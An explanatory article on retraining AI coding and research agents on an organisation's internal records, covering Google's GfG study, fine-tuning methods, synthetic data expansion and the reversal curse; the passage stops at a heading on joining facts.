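# Retraining AI models on a laboratory's own code and research records as a substitute for memory

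## What is the proposal, and which weakness of AI agents is it meant to repair?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a terminal, with little human help. AI laboratories use agents in their own research to write code, launch experiments and read the results. An agent may start with more general knowledge than any researcher at the laboratory, but it lacks what a researcher learns over years there, such as which experiments have already failed and why an odd-looking line of code has to stay. The agent can't build up this knowledge by working at the laboratory, because what it learns in one session does not carry over into the next.

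One proposed remedy is to retrain the model on the laboratory's internal records, meaning everything its work leaves in writing or in logs: code, code reviews, experiment results, documents, chat threads and agent transcripts. The laboratory would train its model on these records, put it back to work, collect the new records it produces, and train again. This cycle, called the retraining loop, would substitute for the memory that the agent lacks.

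The idea has several sources. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how models might learn while in use, describes a scenario in which companies pay for custom versions of a model that a provider keeps updating on their code, internal documentation and Slack messages. Engram, a start-up, is building something similar. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Engram's founders describe training a separate model for each team on the team's documents and its exchanges with agents, though this is their own account. Google has trained its Gemini model on its own engineering records, as Kini, Chandra and colleagues report in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026).

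### Why yesterday's agent knows nothing today

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer or command is complete.

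Training changes a model's weights, but using the model does not. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The article adds that this is fortunate, because if every conversation changed the model, malicious users could corrupt it and well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its original training.

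Everything specific to the task therefore has to reach the model as text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model, and the context window is how much of this text the model can read at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book; MAI-Thinking-1, a model from Microsoft AI (2026), takes up to 256,000, and some others take a million or more. A model learns quickly from text in its window, and a few examples can be enough to teach it a notation or the conventions of a codebase. But this learning exists only in the text and the model's calculations over it. When the session ends, the window empties, and the next session starts from the same weights as before.

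*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes AI agents as having two very good memories with no path between them. It compares this with anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form new ones. In practice, an agent spends much of its time working out where things are. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who gave a talk for Snorkel AI, observes that a coding agent lists and opens a codebase's files again in every session, whereas a person has a rough mental map after one or two tasks.

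Developers work around the problem with written notes and with retrieval, which means searching stored records and placing the relevant passages in the context window. Notes help only if someone has recorded the right things. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes having an agent work for several days on cosmology software, with a progress file as its memory between sessions. He advises listing failed approaches in the file and why each one failed, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. Summaries have the same weakness. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reports that a coding agent would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, once the software had compressed the session into a summary that left out why they had made it.

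AI agents lack continual learning, the ability to gain new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. Patel counts this among the main obstacles to AI that can do a whole job. Snorkel AI (2026) describes a benchmark by Asawa that tests for this ability directly, by measuring whether working on the first nine problems helps a model with the tenth. Keeping old skills matters as much as gaining new ones, because training a model on new data tends to damage its existing abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

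### The faulty data file

A hypothetical laboratory is comparing three recipes for training a small language model, and the run testing one of them fails on its third day. An engineer traces the failure to a data file full of garbled text. She fixes it with a one-line commit (a saved change to the shared code) that makes the training program skip the file. That afternoon she explains in a chat thread that an old conversion script garbled the text, and that other files from the same script probably have the same fault. The team then has to decide whether to repeat the run. The recipe was already doing worse than the other two when the run failed, and two people agree over lunch that finishing it would waste a week of computing time, but nobody writes this down.

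A month later an agent has to prepare a larger comparison on the same data. It needs to know that the line skipping the file is deliberate, or it may remove the line while tidying up. It also needs to know that the old script's other files are suspect and that one result is missing on purpose.

The code contains the line, and the commit shows when it was added. The warning about the other files is in the chat thread, so the agent will find it only if it has access to the chat and some reason to search there for a script it has never come across. Nobody recorded the decision not to repeat the run. Since the records show only a failed run, a fix and no second attempt, a diligent agent would naturally assume that somebody forgot to try again, and would repeat the run itself.

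### How training puts things into the weights

A larger or more capable model would not avoid this mistake. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* notes that a pretrained model of any size can only guess at the contents of the company's own documents, because it was not trained on them. The knowledge has to come from the context window or from further training, of which there are several kinds.

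Pretraining is the first and by far the broadest stage of training. The weights start as random numbers, and the training program adjusts them over an enormous body of general text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, this means raising the sum of log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over every position i.

Mid-training continues in much the same way as pretraining, but on a large body of specialised text, such as code or mathematics. Thinking Machines lists internal company documents among the things a model can learn at this stage. According to Microsoft AI, pretraining and mid-training give a model broad knowledge and skill at prediction, but do not determine how it should behave or approach a long task.

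Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length, usually by combining two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The common form that takes the least computing is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones, called an adapter. Where the original model uses a table of weights W, the adapted model uses W + BA. B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one, and training changes only these two. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, with 16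 columns in B and 16 rows in A, holds about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Transformer likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes. Engram relies largely on adapters. Kini and colleagues ruled out LoRA as too small for a trillion tokens of company records and trained all the weights.

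### The loop, step by step

One round of the loop has six steps.

1. Record. The laboratory keeps its code changes, review comments, run logs, chat threads and agent transcripts, with enough dates and links to show which of them belong together. Without a link between the commit and the chat thread, the fix for the faulty file and the reason for it are two unrelated scraps.
2. Filter. People or programs take out duplicates, passwords, private matters, and material that is wrong or out of date. This calls for judgement, because a mistaken guess in a chat thread looks much like a correct one.
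3. Convert. Raw records seldom have the form of a task, so somebody has to give them one. Kini and colleagues, for instance, turn a settled code review into the original code, the reviewer's comment and the corrected code, and train the model to produce the correction from the other two. The engineer's commit could become an example in the same way, with the error log and the old code as the question and the one-line fix as the answer.
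4. Train. The laboratory chooses a stage and a method, and usually mixes in some of the model's earlier training data to limit forgetting.
5. Test. The new model answers questions about the laboratory's work that its training examples did not include, to see what it has gained. It also repeats general tests of reasoning, coding and safe behaviour, which may reveal losses.
6. Redeploy. The new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) replaces the old one, the agents go back to work with it, and their transcripts and results become material for the next round.

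### Text, demonstrations and outcomes

A laboratory can use the same archive for training in three different ways, and using only one wastes much of the archive.

A record can be used as plain training text. The model trains on design documents or chat threads by predicting the next token, as it did earlier with web text, and picks up facts in the process. The engineer's chat message can only be used this way, because it is a statement about some files and contains no task and nothing to score.

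A model can also learn by imitating what a record shows. Suppose the laboratory logged the commands the engineer used to narrow the fault down from the whole dataset to one file. A model trained on many such logs may learn how people there find faults, which no document spells out. But imitation has a known weakness. Thinking Machines explains that the model is trained only on situations its teacher reached, so if it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it can drift further and further from anything in its training data.

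Lastly, a record can supply an outcome to use as reward: tests pass or fail, a training run finishes or crashes, a reviewer accepts a change or sends it back. The logged result is seldom enough for reinforcement learning, because it scores what somebody did in the past rather than what the model tries now. To train on a crashed run, for example, the laboratory would have to restore the code and data from before the fix, let the model attempt a repair, and check whether the run gets past the point where it crashed. This practice addresses the model's own mistakes, which imitation does not, but each attempt yields little information. Thinking Machines compares it to learning chess without a coach, where the player learns who won but not which move lost the game.

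A commit with working tests can be used in all three ways, a chat thread mostly in one, and the decision made over lunch in none.

### Who does the learning

The agent that helps to find the faulty file on Tuesday still won't remember it on Wednesday. But after the next round of training, every agent that the laboratory starts has the lesson in its weights, including agents on projects whose members never heard of the file. In this sense the organisation does the learning. Human colleagues have to teach each other one at a time, and they take their knowledge with them when they leave. Copies of a model share one set of weights, which can hold the lessons of many people and agents. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents learn while they work and then bring their lessons back to a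 "hive mind model" that absorbs them in batches. The retraining loop requires less of the agents, since they need only leave records.

If the engineer's explanation in the chat thread was wrong, every copy of the shared model may repeat it. Teams also differ in how they like things done, and Engram's founders give such conflicts as a reason for training many small models instead of one. A laboratory that wants a single shared model has to decide whose habits to train into it.

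The loop's usefulness depends first on its speed. The warning about the old script is useful if it reaches the agents before one of them uses another of the script's files, and of little use afterwards. A comment under Patel's 2025 essay, by a co-writer of the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a developer adding a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day. A loop that took a season could deliver such warnings too late. Its usefulness also depends on what the training captures. An agent trained on the chat thread might be wary of the script's other files without a prompt, or it might only repeat the warning when someone asks about it. Finally, it depends on how much of a long-serving researcher's knowledge is like the decision over lunch, which left no record to train on.

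## What happened when Google trained Gemini on its own engineering records?

Google has carried out most of one round of the retraining loop, though for software engineering in general and not for AI research. Its engineers trained a version of Gemini, called Gemini for Google (GfG), on about a trillion tokens of code, review comments, documents and logs, the equivalent of nearly eight million 300-page books. They then deployed it in the tools that Google's developers use every day. Kini and colleagues described GfG in a paper published in May 2026.

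Google is a favourable place to try this. It keeps its billions of lines of code in a single repository. Much of that code relies on libraries, storage systems and build tools that only Google has, so a model trained on public code has never seen them. Maniatis and Tarlow (2023) also explain in *Large sequence models for software development activities* that Google's programming tools have logged every operation on the code for decades, so one could in principle replay the codebase's history edit by edit.

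### DIDACT and Goose

Maniatis and Tarlow used these logs for DIDACT, a method of training models on the process of writing software as well as on the finished code. Each training example consists of a state (a code file), an intent (a reason to change it, such as an error message or a reviewer's comment) and an action (what the developer did in response). The team wrote a small language to keep the actions short, so the model only has to predict one action to rename a variable, even if the name appears in dozens of places in a file.

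In one DIDACT demonstration, a developer deletes a parameter (an input) from a function while another line still uses it. A model given only the current file cannot tell whether the parameter is missing by mistake and should be restored, or whether the developer is halfway through removing it. The agent in the faulty-file example has the same difficulty when it finds a failed run and no second attempt. DIDACT correctly removes the leftover reference because it also receives the recent edits as text in its context window. Training taught it how to use this kind of history, but someone still has to supply the history.

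Google built several tools with this method and tried them with its own staff. One proposes edits in response to code review comments. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023), in *Resolving code review comments with ML*, report that it could handle 52% of comments when the team tuned it so that half of its suggestions would be correct. Developers applied 40 to 50% of the edits they previewed.

Another tool repairs broken builds. A build turns source code into a working program and, at Google, also runs checks on it. *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* (Johnston and Tang, 2024) describes an experiment that gave the tool to a random half of Google's developers for 11 weeks. Those who had it submitted about 2% more code changes per week and spent about 2% less active coding time on each. The team detected no increase in changes that had to be undone later. The experiment compared developers who had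 the tool with developers who had no such tool, so it measured the value of automatic repair. It had no group using a repair tool trained only on public code, which would have been needed to measure how much of that value came from Google's own records.

The next step was to put such data into a general-purpose model. In *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'*, Langley (2024) reported on documents leaked that February about a model for employees only. According to the documents, Goose is a "descendant of Gemini" that was trained on 25 years of Google's engineering expertise and can answer questions about the company's technologies. Its context window of 28,000 tokens, small by current standards, limited how much internal code it could read at once. Langley could not establish whether Goose was fully working, and Google did not comment.

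Four months later, Chandra and Tabachnyk wrote in *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024) that the company was combining its latest Gemini models with the developer data behind DIDACT. They also described a small version of the loop that was already running. Google's code-completion tool logged whether developers accepted, rejected or corrected its suggestions, and the team tuned the next models on these logs. Kini and colleagues do not mention Goose, so it is only a guess that GfG descends from it. The link with DIDACT is firmer, since Maniatis, Tarlow, Frömmgen and Chandra worked on both.

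### From records to training examples

Kini and colleagues sort the training data into six kinds. They give the shares below as an illustrative sample, so the real mixture may differ.

| Kind of data | Illustrative share | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 25% | Code by Google developers, in single files and groups of files |
| Activity timelines | 23% | Tool use, searches and documents opened in the course of a task |
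| Issues and fixes | 22% | Bugs, failed builds and failed tests, with the edits that fixed them |
| Change generation | 20% | Submitted changes, review comments and the resulting edits |
| Knowledge | 5% | Technical documentation, design documents, internal questions and answers |
| Logs and performance | 5% | Traces of running systems, and edits that made programs faster |

Written explanations thus make up a small part of the sample mixture, though 5% of a trillion tokens would still be 50 billion. Most of the rest is code or records of code changes. This suits the team's aims of transforming existing code, answering questions about internal systems and completing code as developers type. A laboratory that wanted to preserve the reasons behind its decisions might choose a very different mixture.

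In the examples made from code reviews, the correction that the model learns to predict takes the form of a difference Δ between the old and new versions of the code. Given the original code C and the reviewer's comment, the training program raises

P(Δ | C, comment).

The training loss counts only the model's predictions of the changed text. Otherwise, much of the training would go into copying unchanged lines.

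Google can extract millions of training examples from repaired builds without anyone reviewing or labelling them. The code editor saves a series of snapshots as the developer works, and the build system records which of them failed. If the build fails at snapshot 2 and succeeds at snapshot 5, the edits between the two must contain the repair. The model learns to predict those edits from the broken code and the error message, which takes the place of a reviewer's comment. One weakness is that the "repair" also includes anything else the developer changed between the two snapshots.

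Activity timelines cover longer stretches of work. The team joins a developer's actions during a task, such as searches, opened files and documents, and edits, into one chronological text, up to the length the model can train on. The model learns to predict later actions from earlier ones. The team also builds longer sequences from bug reports to which developers have attached a series of changes. Of all the data, this comes closest to a record of how an experienced engineer tracks down a fault.

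Logs seldom include what the developer was thinking, so the team took finished changes from the archive and generated a plausible series of searches, file views and reasoning steps that could have led to each one. Training on this data made the model less reliable at calling tools after post-training. Tool calls require exact syntax, and the team blames the wordy style of the generated reasoning. Putting internal data into custom formats caused similar trouble, and the team found it better to keep to formats that Gemini already knew from pretraining.

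### Forgetting, and a fault in the router

The team first took a fully pretrained Gemini and continued its pretraining on the internal data. The resulting model did well on Google's existing code but badly on general programming. They then changed the method in two ways and compared the results on three kinds of benchmark. The figures are the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

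| Model | Data science | Code from a description | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Continued pretraining on internal data | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Final method | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

The first change was replay, which means mixing some of the earlier training data into the new data. Internal records look very different from the general web text that Gemini was originally trained on, and training on them alone does nothing to preserve the model's other skills. With replay, a weight change that damages those skills also makes the model worse at part of its current training data, so training counteracts it.

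The team also started from an earlier checkpoint, before the last phase of Gemini's pretraining, and added the internal data there. Kini and colleagues do not explain in detail why this helps. A likely reason is that the adjustments to a model's weights usually get smaller towards the end of pretraining, so that the weights settle. Adding the new data before this point lets the model learn it along with everything else, without having to disturb weights that have already settled.

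Together, the changes recovered between 70 and 90% of what the model had lost on each benchmark. The published results include no model with only one of the changes, so their effects cannot be separated. The model trained with the final method still scored about 6% lower than ordinary Gemini on writing code from a description, 15% lower on data science and 28% lower on competitive programming. These losses came from a single round of training, and a loop would involve many rounds.

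A different fault came from Gemini's architecture. Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This works well if the tokens are spread fairly evenly. Google's internal data is so uniform that the router kept sending tokens to the same experts, and the model dropped those that exceeded the experts' capacity. Scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through the run. The team had to customise the routing before further training was useful, but they don't describe the new routing. An AI laboratory's records may be just as uniform, so a training set-up that works for general text may need similar changes.

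GfG then went through Gemini's usual post-training, with some Google material added: questions and answers from internal chatbots, examples of code migration (moving old code to newer technology), and logs of developers asking for an edit and then accepting, rejecting or rewriting the result. People checked these examples by hand. The finished model therefore differs from ordinary Gemini because it was trained on Google's records and was also trained further in the kind of help that Google's developers ask for.

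### The test on 29,000 developers

In September 2025, Kini and colleagues randomly assigned 29,000 developers to GfG or the ordinary version of Gemini, without telling them which they had. The larger Pro models, GfG and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for 97% of use. Developers used them mainly as coding agents that plan a task, edit several files and correct their work when tests fail. The analysis covers seven full working days.

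GfG needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, which the team takes to mean that developers had to go back and forth with it less often. It also finished each turn about 9% faster. Developers accepted 4.5% more of its suggested blocks of code, and submitted 11 to 14% more changes made with the agent's help. The code they accepted had a 16.8% higher survival rate.

Kini and colleagues describe survival as accepted code that remains in the final submission. *Googleの社内専用コーディングAI「GfG」、その全容*, an article by 山下 (2026) for the Japanese news site ITmedia, defines it more strictly, as the share of generated lines that remain unmodified after 14 days. Under either definition the figure is relative, so if half the lines had survived with ordinary Gemini, about 58% would have survived with GfG. The team does not publish the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how high survival was with ordinary Gemini.

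Developers found GfG's code only slightly more acceptable at first sight than ordinary Gemini's, but they kept noticeably more of it. This may be because ordinary Gemini's code looked right but then failed on some local detail. The developers' comments support this explanation, since they reported that ordinary Gemini took significantly more turns to get Google's build rules and imports (the lines that tell a program which libraries to use) right. People get such details wrong until they know a codebase.

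The experiment is large and randomised, which makes it much better evidence than a company's usual claims for its own tools. But it was not fully blind for some developers in the control group, who complained that the model had become worse and looked for ways around the experiment to get GfG back. They had evidently used GfG before, and their habits may have fitted it better, which would exaggerate its advantage. On the other hand, anyone who did get GfG back while still counted in the control group would have made the difference look smaller. Seven days is also too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

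The results also don't show which part of the training helped. Code would survive longer if the model had learned Google's libraries from the trillion tokens, but it might also survive longer if the model had only learned from the post-training logs what Google's developers tend to accept. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed a third group using a Gemini model with the extra post-training but without the internal mid-training data.

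The comparison model, Gemini 2.5, was also old. Gemini 3 already existed when Kini and colleagues wrote, but they used 2.5 because their internal test data was most complete for it. Google has since unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon, which Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, describes as its most capable model yet. A newer model may be better at working out unfamiliar code from what it reads during the task, which would narrow GfG's lead. But it would still start each session without knowing Google's build rules, so some of the lead might remain.

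Kini and colleagues also describe several large jobs that GfG has done at Google. It helped the advertising business change numerical identifiers from 32 to 64 bits, which the team estimates took half as long as doing it by hand. It also updated 5,359 old test files in three months, and people committed about 87% of its code without changes. These cases show that the model is useful in practice, but they compare it with manual work, not with Gemini without the internal training. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, the paper behind the migration cases, describes itself as an experience report and makes no comparison with other approaches.

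### Gains and losses on benchmarks

The team also ran both models on standard benchmarks and reports GfG's scores as a multiple of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GfG scored 1.05 on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from public software projects, and 1.13 on a code-editing test that uses a search-and-replace format. The team attributes the code-editing score to the review data, in which each comment belongs to a particular piece of code.

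GfG scored below the baseline on several tests. It reached 0.84 of the baseline score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, 0.94 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, 0.94 on code editing in another format, and 0.96 on a test that combines images and text. Kini and colleagues call the differences on the exam and the olympiad problems marginal, and conclude that training preserved the model's fundamental intelligence. Small gains on abstract puzzles (1.04) and graduate-level reasoning (1.03) give that conclusion some support, but a 16% loss on the broadest test of expert knowledge is hard to call marginal. The loss would matter more to an AI laboratory than to most software companies, because researchers draw on mathematics and other sciences and may not notice at once that their agent has become worse at them.

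The scores on Google's internal benchmarks are more puzzling. GfG reached 1.05 on typical tasks of a Google engineer and 1.04 on code transformations, so it gained no more on Google's own work than on public software projects. If its main advantage were knowledge of Google, it should have gained more on Google's internal tasks. Perhaps those tasks come with enough surrounding code that a model can pick up the local conventions as it reads. Or perhaps much of what GfG learned from a trillion tokens of edits is a general skill at changing existing code. The difference matters to a laboratory that hopes to replace memory with retraining, because a general skill of this kind would not tell an agent which experiments have already failed.

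### Google's coding push in 2026

In April 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a team to improve Gemini's programming. Its leader, Sebastian Borgeaud, had previously run the pretraining of Google's models. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Google was relying more heavily on models trained on its internal code. The company cannot release these models, but they could speed up its own work and help it build better public ones. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) and heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* give much the same account. All three articles rely on The Information's unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. None of them identifies the internal models as GfG, though the description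 fits.

The purpose is closer to the retraining loop than anything in the GfG paper. The Decoder reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself. A strong coding agent, combined with AI that can handle mathematics and run experiments, might eventually do much of AI researchers' work. Brin also required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex tasks, which would incidentally produce many agent transcripts. The articles don't say whether Google trains on them.

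Training Gemini on internal records does not appear to have given Google a decisive advantage in AI coding. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026), based on separate interviews, describes leaders worried about falling behind Anthropic and other rivals. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that some DeepMind teams had permission to use Anthropic's Claude Code alongside Google's own models. Engineers would have little reason to want Claude Code if familiarity with Google's code always outweighed general ability. Doubts continued into the autumn, when Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported that people with access to Gemini 4 said it struggled with certain coding tasks, which Google disputes. That complaint concerns a public model, so it provides little direct evidence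 about GfG.

### What the GfG study leaves open

The paper's most obvious gap is the lack of a direct comparison with retrieval, which Kini and colleagues say gives mixed results because it depends on how well the search works. They also don't specify which internal documents and code the agents in the test could search. If ordinary Gemini had little access to them, better search might have produced some of the same gains without any training. Google evidently considers search useful, since Google Cloud offers customers a feature that indexes their private code and searches it when writing new code.

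The paper is also limited to records of human work. It excludes analysis of trajectories (step-by-step records of a task) generated by agents, although the post-training logs do contain the model's own suggestions and developers' reactions to them. Agent trajectories would probably be the main training data in a mature loop. According to Jacobs, AI already generates about 75% of Google's new code, which engineers then review. A laboratory whose agents do most of the work will have fewer and fewer purely human records to train on, and the GfG results don't show whether agent records would work as well.

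Software engineering is an easier case than research in one important way, since builds and code reviews end in a clear outcome more often than experiments do. The training sources that Kini and colleagues list do not include chat, an omission that would matter to researchers. The training data would include the engineer's warning about the other faulty files only if she had also put it in a document or on the internal question-and-answer site.

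Kini and colleagues also don't describe a retraining loop. They explain how to build a version of GfG, but they don't give the cut-off date of its data, the interval between versions or any plan for updating it. Their method makes frequent updates awkward because it starts from an unfinished checkpoint of one particular Gemini model. When a new generation of Gemini arrives, the team has to train on the internal data again to bring GfG up to date with it. Meanwhile, Google's codebase changes continuously, as the team acknowledges.

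There is also no published evidence on how accurately GfG answers factual questions about Google, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay in the code. One of its original purposes was to answer employees' questions about internal systems, and during training the team tested it on questions about code with expert-verified answers. The team published no scores for these questions, and both internal benchmarks in its results measure coding.

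## How do facts from internal documents get into a model, and how well can it use them?

GfG's published scores don't show how well it recalls facts about Google, but researchers have tested factual recall directly in other models. They usually train a model on text containing facts that can't have been in its earlier training data, such as the birthplaces of invented people, then test it on those facts without including the text in the prompt.

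### Why a single statement is not enough

Suppose the engineer's chat message contains the sentence "The old conversion script garbled the text in file 17." One pass of next-token training on that sentence makes the model slightly more likely to predict "file 17" after the words before it. The training program makes the same kind of adjustment whether a message contains an important warning or a lunch order.

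Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that a model assigns a fact a higher probability each time it trains on that fact, and that later training on other text reverses some of this gain. A fact that appears only once is therefore unlikely to last. Copying the same sentence a thousand times is a poor remedy, because models trained on duplicated text forgot faster.

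A model can also memorise a sentence word for word and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on them from scratch. They fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with questions about the other half. When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies but answered almost none of the questions. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not help. Accuracy rose sharply when the training data contained several versions of each biography, with varied wording and order.

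To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li examined where the facts appeared in the models' internal calculations. A model trained on varied biographies attached a person's facts to the person's name, so a question containing the name could retrieve them. A model trained on single biographies spread the facts over all the surrounding words, which a question does not supply. Similarly, a model might complete the engineer's message from its opening words but have no answer when an agent asks which file the script damaged.

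When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about some people into the training data from the start, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people they had seen only in a single biography. Including varied biographies of some people also improved recall of facts about people with only one. Restating part of a laboratory's archive might therefore make the rest easier to use, although internal records are far less uniform than biographies that all contain the same six kinds of fact.

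### Turning a few documents into many

Training data contains many versions of public knowledge because thousands of people have written about it, but nobody has written other versions of an internal chat thread. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a language model to write the missing versions. Its method, EntiGraph, works on one document at a time.

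1. A language model reads the document and lists its main entities, meaning the people, things and ideas in it. The chat thread might yield file 17, the conversion script, the failed run, the one-line fix and the script's other files.
2. The model takes two or three entities at a time and writes a new text on how they relate to each other in the document, which it still has in its context window. Five entities make ten pairs and ten groups of three, which gives twenty texts. One might describe the script's likely effect on its other files, and another the connection between file 17 and the failed run.
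3. The laboratory continues the pretraining of its model on the new texts, with some general text mixed in as replay.

The team tried this on 265 articles and short books. GPT-4 expanded their 1.3 million tokens about 350-fold, to 455 million. After training on the expanded text, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 56.2% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 39.5%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Training on the original texts alone made the model worse. Paraphrases helped less than EntiGraph's texts, and the team stopped producing paraphrases at 38 million tokens because the gap was already clear.

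It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model in which a document is a network of links between entities and training memorises only the links it sees. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, EntiGraph can write a text that links A to C directly. After t rounds of this, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly

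p + C × (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

Here p is the share that the source states outright, and C is the further share that somebody could work out by following chains of links. Some links are easier to find than others, so the formula has a separate term for each kind. μ(k) is the proportion of links of kind k, and aₖ is the chance that a single round supplies a given link of that kind. The program finds easier links earlier, which fits the way accuracy rose in the experiment. The total can't exceed p + C, however many rounds the program runs. Rewriting therefore can't recover the decision made over lunch, because no chain of recorded facts leads to it.

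EntiGraph processes every document in the same way, whereas Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had the model generate study strategies for each document, such as arranging events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or drawing an analogy. The model then carried out each strategy to produce training text. The team compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about four billion words with each method that writes new text. One test had 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. The other, FinanceBench, covers companies' financial filings, and many of its questions require some reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

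| Method | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench, looking up a fact | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Repeating the documents | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| No training, but the document in view | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

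Models trained with Active Reading did nearly as well on the Wikipedia questions as models given the document to read, but much worse on the financial ones. Active Reading probably beat the other training methods because its training text was more varied. The synthetic questions and answers covered more of the test answers but were much more alike.

Telling the model what kind of test to prepare for raised its Wikipedia score by only three points and lowered its FinanceBench scores. This is good news for a laboratory, which can't predict what its agents will need to know. *SPA* (2026), a simple expansion method intended as a baseline, also works when the questions aren't known in advance.

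Recall can also drop as the archive grows. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, the model recalled substantially fewer facts from the original ones, even though the set still covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. Raising the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and mixing in much more general text restored recall. The team then expanded six million articles into a trillion tokens and trained a model on these and a trillion tokens of general text. It correctly answered 23.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, the benchmark from which they had drawn their Wikipedia questions, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama model. It also scored higher than Meta's own model with 405 billion parameters.

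Researchers disagree about how much synthetic text is worth generating. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) repeated the test on the 265 articles and books with up to 700 million tokens and found that the gains from every existing recipe levelled off. Questions and answers taught the model more per token than synthetic documents did. *DKL* (2026) reports near-best results with questions and answers totalling half the length of the source, and generating eight times as much text improved those results by only 2.24%. But *DKL* also changes the training method, so it doesn't show that EntiGraph's method would work as well with less text.

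### Facts that work in one direction

Even when a model has learned a fact well, it may be unable to recall it in the reverse order. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, with 30 paraphrases of each. For people whose descriptions came before their names in training, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. For people whose names always came first, it did so 0.0% of the time, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

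The paraphrases didn't help because they all kept the original order. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but not of A after B. A model that has the same sentence in its context window can reverse it easily.

This affects the warning about the script. If the records always name the script before the files it produced, a model trained on them may be able to list the files when given the script's name. But an agent preparing a dataset is more likely to start from a file and need to know which script produced it.

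The earliest remedies changed the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. The problem still exists, but researchers now understand it better. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces it to word order rather than to difficulty with the meaning of a reversed relation. Models in its experiments that saw facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, also changed the training data, and raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50%. That model is tiny by current standards, so a leading laboratory's models may not share its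 remaining errors.

A laboratory that expands its records can largely avoid the reversal problem by stating each important fact in both orders in the new texts. Correcting a fact later may be harder. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines whether training methods that fix the problem teach the model one fact that works in both directions or only add a second memory entry for the reverse question. If they add a second entry, correcting the fact in one direction could leave the old version in place in the other.

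### Joining two facts

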